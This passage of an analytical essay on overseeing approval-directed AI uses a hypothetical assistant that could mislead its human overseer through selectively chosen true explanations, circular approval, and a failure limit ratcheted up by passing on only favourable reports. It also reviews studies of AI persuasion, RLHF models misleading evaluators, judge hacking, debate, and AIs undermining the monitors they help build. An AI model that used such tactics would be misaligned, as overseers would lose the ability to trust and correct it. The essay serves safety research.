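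A commenter doubted that people had solved the second difficulty, because the cleverest people often go into mathematics, where others can check their work, instead of philosophy or long-term strategy, where others can't. Perhaps human approval also fails to guide work that the approvers don't understand. The commenter also saw nothing that would correct an imagined judge who drifted away from what is actually good, whereas a real idol can object. Byrnes replied that he was claiming only that some people occasionally act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. So a brain can work this way, and he wants to find out how.

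That reply shows that such a motive exists, but Hugh needs to know how reliable it is. A person who is honest out of pride can still slip once a year. Arthur would have to choose honesty far more often, and could think of far more tricks. Another commenter asked what would happen if an AI took its pride from the approval of its own copies. If hundreds of Arthurs admired one another, each might have a stable imagined judge whose values gradually moved away from Hugh's.

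The same commenter suggested that when the judge doesn't understand a new concept, developers could reward the AI for explaining it until the simulated person could repeat the experiments. Arthur also started without the concept, so it is either nonsense, which the judge should reject, or a combination of ideas closer to ones Hugh already has. This might work for the pattern of failures, which Hugh could test on spare machines. It works less well when he has no experiment to repeat, because the reward then favours explanations that make him feel he has understood.

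### Searching for the judge's mistakes

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects to any design in which the AI mainly seeks high ratings from an evaluator, because an agent that searches for highly rated plans will also find plans that the evaluator rates highly by mistake. He applies this objection to approval-directed agents, whose evaluator is some idealized form of human approval.

Suppose one possible explanation in 10,000 would mislead Hugh into giving a perfect rating, while no honest explanation gets more than 0.9. Arthur chooses whichever explanation it expects Hugh to rate highest, so it can mislead him without intending to. If Arthur considers ten explanations at random, the chance that a misleading one is among them is about 0.1%. If it considers 10,000, the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 there is almost certain to be one. Hugh judges equally well in all three cases.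 A quantilizer that picked at random from the best tenth of the same explanations would have at most a 0.1% chance of choosing a misleading one, however many it considered.

Turner does not object to evaluation itself. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not in danger from his own judgement. He would be if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

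Byrnes replied that Turner was really objecting to simple evaluators, which never learn, ignore whether a plan looks shady, and face an enormous range of possible plans. He also thought that giving an AI its own values would only hide the conflict. If a programmer wants an AI to value diamonds, and the AI's idea of a diamond differs slightly from his, the AI will make things he doesn't count as diamonds. The programmer will think the AI exploited an error, while the AI will think it found a clever way to make diamonds. After further discussion, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

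Rohin Shah questioned whether the two kinds of agent differ as much as Turner believed. Both choose plans using a model of the plans' consequences or quality, and in both cases the model has to detect plans that would fool it. An evaluator that considers the whole plan and marks down anything that would trick or replace it might do well enough. In his view, the outcome depends on how often the evaluator fails to detect such plans.

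Turner answered that training also affects which plans an AI thinks of. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans, as well as grading the same plans differently. An agent rewarded in training for high marks will tend to think of studying the evaluator, while one that cares about diamonds will tend to think about diamonds. Shah agreed that the plans would differ, but said Turner then had to explain what training would produce the right values. A child whose parents want him to value hard work might come to value difficulty instead, choose harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. Turner guessed that they mostly disagreed about which kind of motive was easier to give an AI. He rated giving an AI the intended motive "moderate/hard" if the motive was a value of its own, and "very very hard" if it was to earn an evaluator's marks. He thought Shah would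 say "hard" for both.

Turner's objection applies directly to the basic Arthur, which by definition picks the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano knew that the word "most" in "the action its users would most approve of" could be unsettling, but in his defence of maximization on Arbital he argued that the concerns behind that unease were probably not deal-breakers. He had also written that attempts to build a goal-directed agent run into precisely analogous problems. Another researcher went further and suggested that a wrong prediction of approval would almost certainly not turn Arthur against people, because nobody selects Arthur for its success at raising a signal. That argument is reasonable if Arthur chooses between a few ordinary options and consults a separate predictor about each, but much less so if developers train Arthur on ratings, because training then selects whatever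 raises them. Internal approval-direction would address Turner's point about which plans Arthur thinks of, but only if Hugh could recognise a search for his mistakes from its individual steps.

### Approval that supports itself

In the same 2014 discussion, another commenter asked what would happen if the AI convinced its overseer that its actions were fine because he would approve of its method, and that its method was fine because he would approve of its actions. Each approval would then depend only on the other. We can call this circular approval when the method selects the explanation that gets the method approved.

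Suppose Arthur has learned to avoid complaints instead of following the 1% rule. When Hugh asks how it estimates risk, Arthur considers a thousand accurate descriptions and selects the one with the highest predicted approval. It says, "I compare each update with the record of earlier updates on the same kind of server." This is true, but it leaves out that the record consists of complaints. Hugh likes the answer and approves the method. He then approves of how Arthur explained itself, because the explanation was short, clear and apparently accurate. If challenged, Hugh can defend the explanation by saying that it came from an approved method, and defend the method by pointing to the explanation.

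We can work out how much Hugh has learned. Say that he starts out 90% confident that the method is sound. If a colleague with no interest in the result explains it to him, he approves 95% of sound methods and 30% of flawed ones. His approval should then raise his confidence to

(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30) ≈ 96.6%.

If the method can pick its own explanation from a thousand, Hugh approves sound methods 99% of the time and flawed ones 97%. The same calculation now gives a 90.2% chance that an approved method is sound, so Hugh has learned almost nothing from approving it, although he probably feels surer. Approving the way Arthur explained itself doesn't help, because he would base that judgement on the same explanation.

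This can happen without Arthur planning a deception. A model trained on Hugh's ratings can learn to give whichever accurate description Hugh likes best, which produces the same figures. The circularity also doesn't prove that the method is bad, because a sound method would come with an attractive explanation too. Hugh therefore can't use the explanation to tell a sound method from a bad one. He needs evidence that Arthur didn't select, such as the test in which Hugh adds irrelevant complaints to the record and checks whether the estimate changes.

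The answer to the 2014 commenter also helps here. Before Arthur describes anything to Hugh, it can ask him to rate its proposed way of choosing a description. Hugh would give a low rating to "the accurate description most likely to win your approval" and a high one to "the description that best lets you predict what I will do". Arthur then gives him the second description, which would have to mention the complaints. This breaks the circle as long as Arthur honestly describes both ways of choosing and the stand-in for Hugh rates them as Hugh would.

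### Ten small changes

The unpersuaded Hugh is a good judge of the next change, but after he agrees to it, he is no longer the same judge. Suppose Hugh will accept any increase of up to a quarter in a failure limit he is used to, and refuses anything larger. Arthur proposes raising the 1% limit by 20%. It asks Hugh beforehand whether it may present its case, and he agrees. He accepts the new limit of 1.2% and gets used to it. Arthur then proposes another 20%, and the Hugh who is used to 1.2% agrees again. After ten rounds the limit is

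1% × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2%.

In the first round, Hugh would have refused a limit of 6.2% outright. If 5,000 updates a year went in at that limit, the company could expect 310 failures instead of 50. Yet Arthur never approached Hugh without his permission, which Hugh gave each time before hearing that round's case.

When the test was cut by one minute sixty times, Hugh failed to add up the changes, but his view of testing stayed the same, so he could look back and see that something had gone wrong. Here, however, the limit he considers acceptable rises with the limit itself. In the tenth round he is used to 5.2%, and raising it by another fifth seems modest.

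Arthur can produce this result using only accurate information. Suppose twenty accurate reports about server failures come in over a year. Ten would each persuade Hugh to raise the limit by 20%, and the other ten would each persuade him to lower it by 20%. If he reads all twenty, the limit ends up at about 0.7%. If Arthur passes on only the ten that would persuade him to raise the limit, it ends up at 6.2%. In each round, Hugh has no objection to reading a true report, and nobody asks him about the reports he doesn't see.

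One remedy is to refer every change to the first Hugh, or to a model of him. If he refused to let the limit more than double, he would stop the drift in the fourth round. But suppose the company has since bought a system that restores a failed server in a minute. A limit of 6% might now be sensible for most machines, and the first Hugh, who remembers outages that lasted all afternoon, would still refuse it. Arthur could tell him about the new system first. Then somebody would have to decide what else to tell him, and after a year of briefings he would be in much the same position as the later Hugh.

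Christiano wanted the overseer to be able to change. He wrote on Arbital that approval-directed agents want their overseers to become wiser and know more, so the overseer changes but the overseer's values stay stable. He also worried about change that came too quickly. Someone who thinks about a question for a very long time may come to care less about the real world, even if nobody tries to persuade him, so Christiano preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. He expected people to move to more powerful overseers gradually, because small changes are easier to predict and each one can draw on better assistants than the last.

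Gradual change protects Hugh against a sudden change in his views and gives him time to notice mistakes that have visible effects. It protects him less against the ten increases, because each is small and easy to predict, and Arthur is the assistant that helps him assess them. Christiano's distinction between a changing overseer and stable values is also hard to apply here, because a 1% limit depends on both how much damage Hugh believes a failure does and how much damage he finds acceptable. He might raise the limit because he has learned that servers now recover in a minute, or because he has grown used to failures and his values have changed, and he may explain both changes in the same words.

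Under a narrower rule, the first Hugh would decide how Arthur may choose what to show Hugh, and later Hughs would decide the limit. The first Hugh could require Arthur to pass on every report relevant to the limit, whether it supports the limit or counts against it. The new recovery system could then still change Hugh's mind, but Arthur would break the rule if he showed Hugh only ten of the twenty reports. To check whether Arthur had followed the rule, someone would have to look at the reports Hugh never received.

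## How easily are evaluators persuaded, and what protects them?

Hugh's failure limit reached 6.2% because ten reports in a row persuaded him. Whether a real overseer would be persuaded like that depends partly on how much an AI can change people's opinions in conversation. Researchers have measured this, though mostly with members of the public.

### Thirteen points in a quarter of an hour

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or one of several leading AI models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Compared with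 a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI raised agreement by about 13 points, more than a conversation with a human persuader did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Competitive debaters, four of them world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
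| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had picked their own issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still finished 4.1 points behind it. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

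The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the coached debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and persuaded no better than the debaters. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false.

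Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 13 points to about 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But Hugh talks to Arthur every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

Persuading a trained overseer to approve a method differs from persuading the public on a policy. Hugh knows he is dealing with an AI, and he can open the logs, run a trial or take a week to decide. Knowledge gave only slight protection in these experiments, where the AI's lead over people was 5.4 points among better-informed listeners and 7.0 among less-informed ones. But those listeners' knowledge was about the policy, which is different from being able to test a claim, as Hugh can. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) write in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that researchers have acknowledged the threat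 to the people who control AI but have not yet studied it systematically. An overseer may also give way without hearing any argument. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Raters who could check the work

An older experiment is closer to Hugh's job because its participants had to decide whether an AI's work was correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, using reward models or simple tests that imitated human ratings. They then asked people to judge work the models produced before and after training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer about a long passage. Ten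 students had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own tests.

The training hardly made the work more correct, but it made the mistakes harder to catch. The share of wrong programs that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. For wrong answers about the passages, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. With the first reward model, the evaluators' verdicts after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

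Without being told to mislead anyone, the models learned to invent or select evidence and to argue for a wrong answer without contradicting themselves. Their faulty programs became harder to read, yet passed all of the three to five tests that a student typically wrote. The students spent slightly longer on each program than before, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong work misled people far less often, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem.

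These models were weak by today's standards, and the time limits were tight. Hugh could spend longer on the 1% rule. But if he always tests Arthur's estimates on the same few simple updates, and training rewards whatever passes, Arthur may learn to handle those updates and little else.

Later experiments have found the same problem with an AI as the judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which used small models, one judge came to accept 99.97% of the trained model's wrong answers when they were complete and 97% when they were cut off at the length limit.

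### A challenger with something to lose

Christiano mainly protects against such a judge by giving it help from a second AI that looks for faults in the first AI's proposals. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a protocol for two learning systems, A and B, and a human operator. In the server example, A is Arthur and the operator is Hugh.

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases the system takes it immediately.
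2. In the other 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B gets 0.
3. If B challenges, Hugh investigates. He can start as many further AI helpers as he likes. They work by the same rules, except that every one of their proposals goes to a challenger.
4. Hugh pays A +1 if the action seems good and −1 if it doesn't. He pays B +1 if the challenge was appropriate and −1 if it wasn't.
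5. The system takes no action, whatever Hugh decided, and A makes a new proposal.

B could protect Hugh from every bad action by challenging everything, but it would lose by doing so. If p is the chance that Hugh will find a challenge appropriate, B can expect

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

from making it, and 0 from keeping quiet. A challenge therefore pays only when p is above one half. If one proposal in 100 is bad and Hugh always judges correctly, a B that challenges all of them loses 0.98 points each time on average.

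The last step also means Hugh scores only actions the system never carries out. This is Christiano's protection against the argument that would convert Hugh.

At 5,000 updates a year, B would see only about 50. Even for those, an equal reward and penalty for challenges is badly suited to rare disasters. If B sees a 30% chance that an update will wipe the payroll, its expected score for challenging is −0.4, so it keeps quiet. Hugh could raise the reward for a justified challenge to +9 and leave the penalty for a false alarm at −1. B would then challenge whenever it saw more than a 10% chance of disaster, and Hugh might have to put up with nine false alarms for every real one.

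A more basic difficulty is that p measures what Hugh will conclude, which may be wrong. B gains by convincing him that a sound update is dangerous, and loses by pointing out a real flaw that he won't believe. Christiano hoped that AI systems would be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them, and that Hugh and his helpers together could judge those explanations as well as the helpers could alone. He also hoped that A would never find a bad action that could withstand criticism. He distinguished attacks that the overseer can recover from, such as a lie that B can rebut, from attacks that he can't, such as a threat or a break-in that registers his approval before B has spoken.

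### What happens when a critic joins in

Christiano stressed that engineers could already write the code for this protocol. Recent experiments have tested something similar. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge saw only the solution in one version, while in the other the model in training also played a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. If a share r of the judge's votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r.

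Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning which wrong answers the judge would accept. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before. The best accuracy during training was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Keeping the judge reliable matters more than the 2-point gap in best accuracy, because a company that can't check answers can't tell when to stop training.

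But the critic had to be restrained. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless designers restrict it, but they admit that a short limit can keep it from explaining a real flaw properly. The persuasion experiments involved the same trade-off. Holding the AI to human length removed its advantage, but people felt they had learned less from it. If Hugh limits Arthur to 50 words, Arthur will find it harder to overwhelm him, but also to tell him everything he needs to know.

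To be useful, a critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming problems and visual puzzles, with a critic that was free to agree. In three pairs, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to report the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added nothing measurable. With only five pairs, this explanation of when critics help is tentative, but it suggests that when a critic tells Hugh that update 4,512 clashes with last spring's settings, he should check the settings himself.

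### Judges who hear both sides

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Suppose Arthur says update 4,512 is safe. Its opponent says the update needs a library the payroll server lacks. Arthur cites the server's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation describes an older version. Hugh can settle the matter by looking up one version number, without understanding the whole update.

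Early experiments gave mixed results on whether debate helps. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that studies in 2023 and 2024 found debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. But a 2024 study found that when the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

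Carro's team ran experiments with 507 human judges and ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, and gave the judges no such hidden text. Judges chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison group, a single AI argued for one of the statements, which might be the false one. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a mistaken general belief about their topic.

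| What human judges experienced | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so any experience that made people doubt their first answers might have produced some of its gain. After the debate, judges were still wrong about two times in five. Discussion among the judges added nothing to their gains from reading.

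Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from about 85% to 79%, which may be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. A company that replaced Hugh with a cheaper AI judge couldn't assume that debate would help that judge as it seems to have helped people.

Debaters can also exploit judges' cognitive biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided with the debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 trials, or 62%. That figure doesn't show how often they would have chosen the same side without that argument. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to decide more accurately, although the sample was small.

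### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate depends on the honest side being able to point to the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to show how this can fail. A quick test can show that a huge product of two primes isn't prime, even when nobody can find its factors in practice. A dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false but not which. Whichever range the opponent attacks, the dishonest debater splits it again, and the opponent will almost certainly end up with a range that contains no factor. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

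An overseer approving a method is vulnerable to the same trick. "The 1% rule works for all million kinds of update" is a claim that no kind will cause serious trouble, just as the dishonest debater claims that no range contains a factor. Arthur can split this claim into a million smaller ones. Even if Arthur's opponent has good general reasons to think the rule fails somewhere, it may not be able to say where.

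In the 2025 protocol, the prover still splits its claim into parts, but the opposing AI, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part where it thinks the estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until they reach a question small enough for a person to judge.

Suppose Arthur divides its case for an update into four parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each part a 75% chance of being true, but gives the whole case almost none. If Arthur picks a part at random and says that the estimate is too low, it is right three times in four, by 25 points. The fourth time it is wrong by 75 points. On average it gains

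0.75 × 25 − 0.25 × 75 = 0.

Arthur therefore can't profit from a flaw that it has hidden even from itself. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every part of its case and the case is stable. Against a dishonest prover, an estimator can hold its own on average, even when the case is unstable and the parts are too hard to solve, with effort not too far above the prover's. "Stable" means that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a chance of at most

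ρ × ε,

where ρ is a modest number. Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies support. The majority survives even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be flawed, and ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs each of 50 claims to be true, ρ can be as high as 50. When the only available case for a good update is unstable, the protocol rejects it. This is the safer mistake, though Hugh would lose some good updates.

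In the proof, each extra part multiplies the bound on the estimator's work by roughly eight, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a July 2026 revision corrects it. The result is purely mathematical. It also takes the judgement of the human judge, Hugh, on the final small question as the standard of truth, so it offers no protection if Arthur can persuade him there.

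### Helpers with the same blind spots

All the experiments on critics and debate used single answers: a solution to a problem, a program, a puzzle, or a choice between two statements. None asked a judge to approve a procedure that would make later decisions. In the closest test, Carro's judges read a debate on one point and then answered a question about another. They got 58.4% right, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. Approving a method requires this kind of carry-over, because Hugh discusses only a few cases but his approval covers thousands. Mathematics and programming also let researchers check every verdict against a known answer, which Hugh lacks when he approves the 1% rule.

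The helpers may also make the same mistakes as the AI they are checking. Kenton's solver and critic were the same model with different instructions, and both of Carro's debaters were copies of Claude. Competition gives a copy a reason to mention a flaw, but doesn't help it notice one that the other copy missed. Shared mistakes also limit how much a panel of judges can improve on a single judge. If three judges were each right 89% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. In *SLMJury* (2026), which compared small AI judges, the best panel of three reached only 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge, because the top judges mostly failed on the same cases.

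Using different models as judges may help somewhat. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of seven AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were a mixture of models, but seemed to lower it slightly when all seven were copies of one model. The copies tended to settle on the majority view, right or wrong, and those in the minority gave up their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

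Christiano recommended passing everything A and B wrote through a slightly less intelligent filter before Hugh saw it. He later withdrew the idea because A and B might find ways to communicate with the filter, and its limits would then be a poor guide to what they could do together. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises a related objection to relying on human oversight, which is that AI systems could attack the oversight itself if they help write the monitors and logging software later used to oversee AI. Arthur maintains the company's servers, which will include the one that runs the challenger unless Hugh arranges otherwise.
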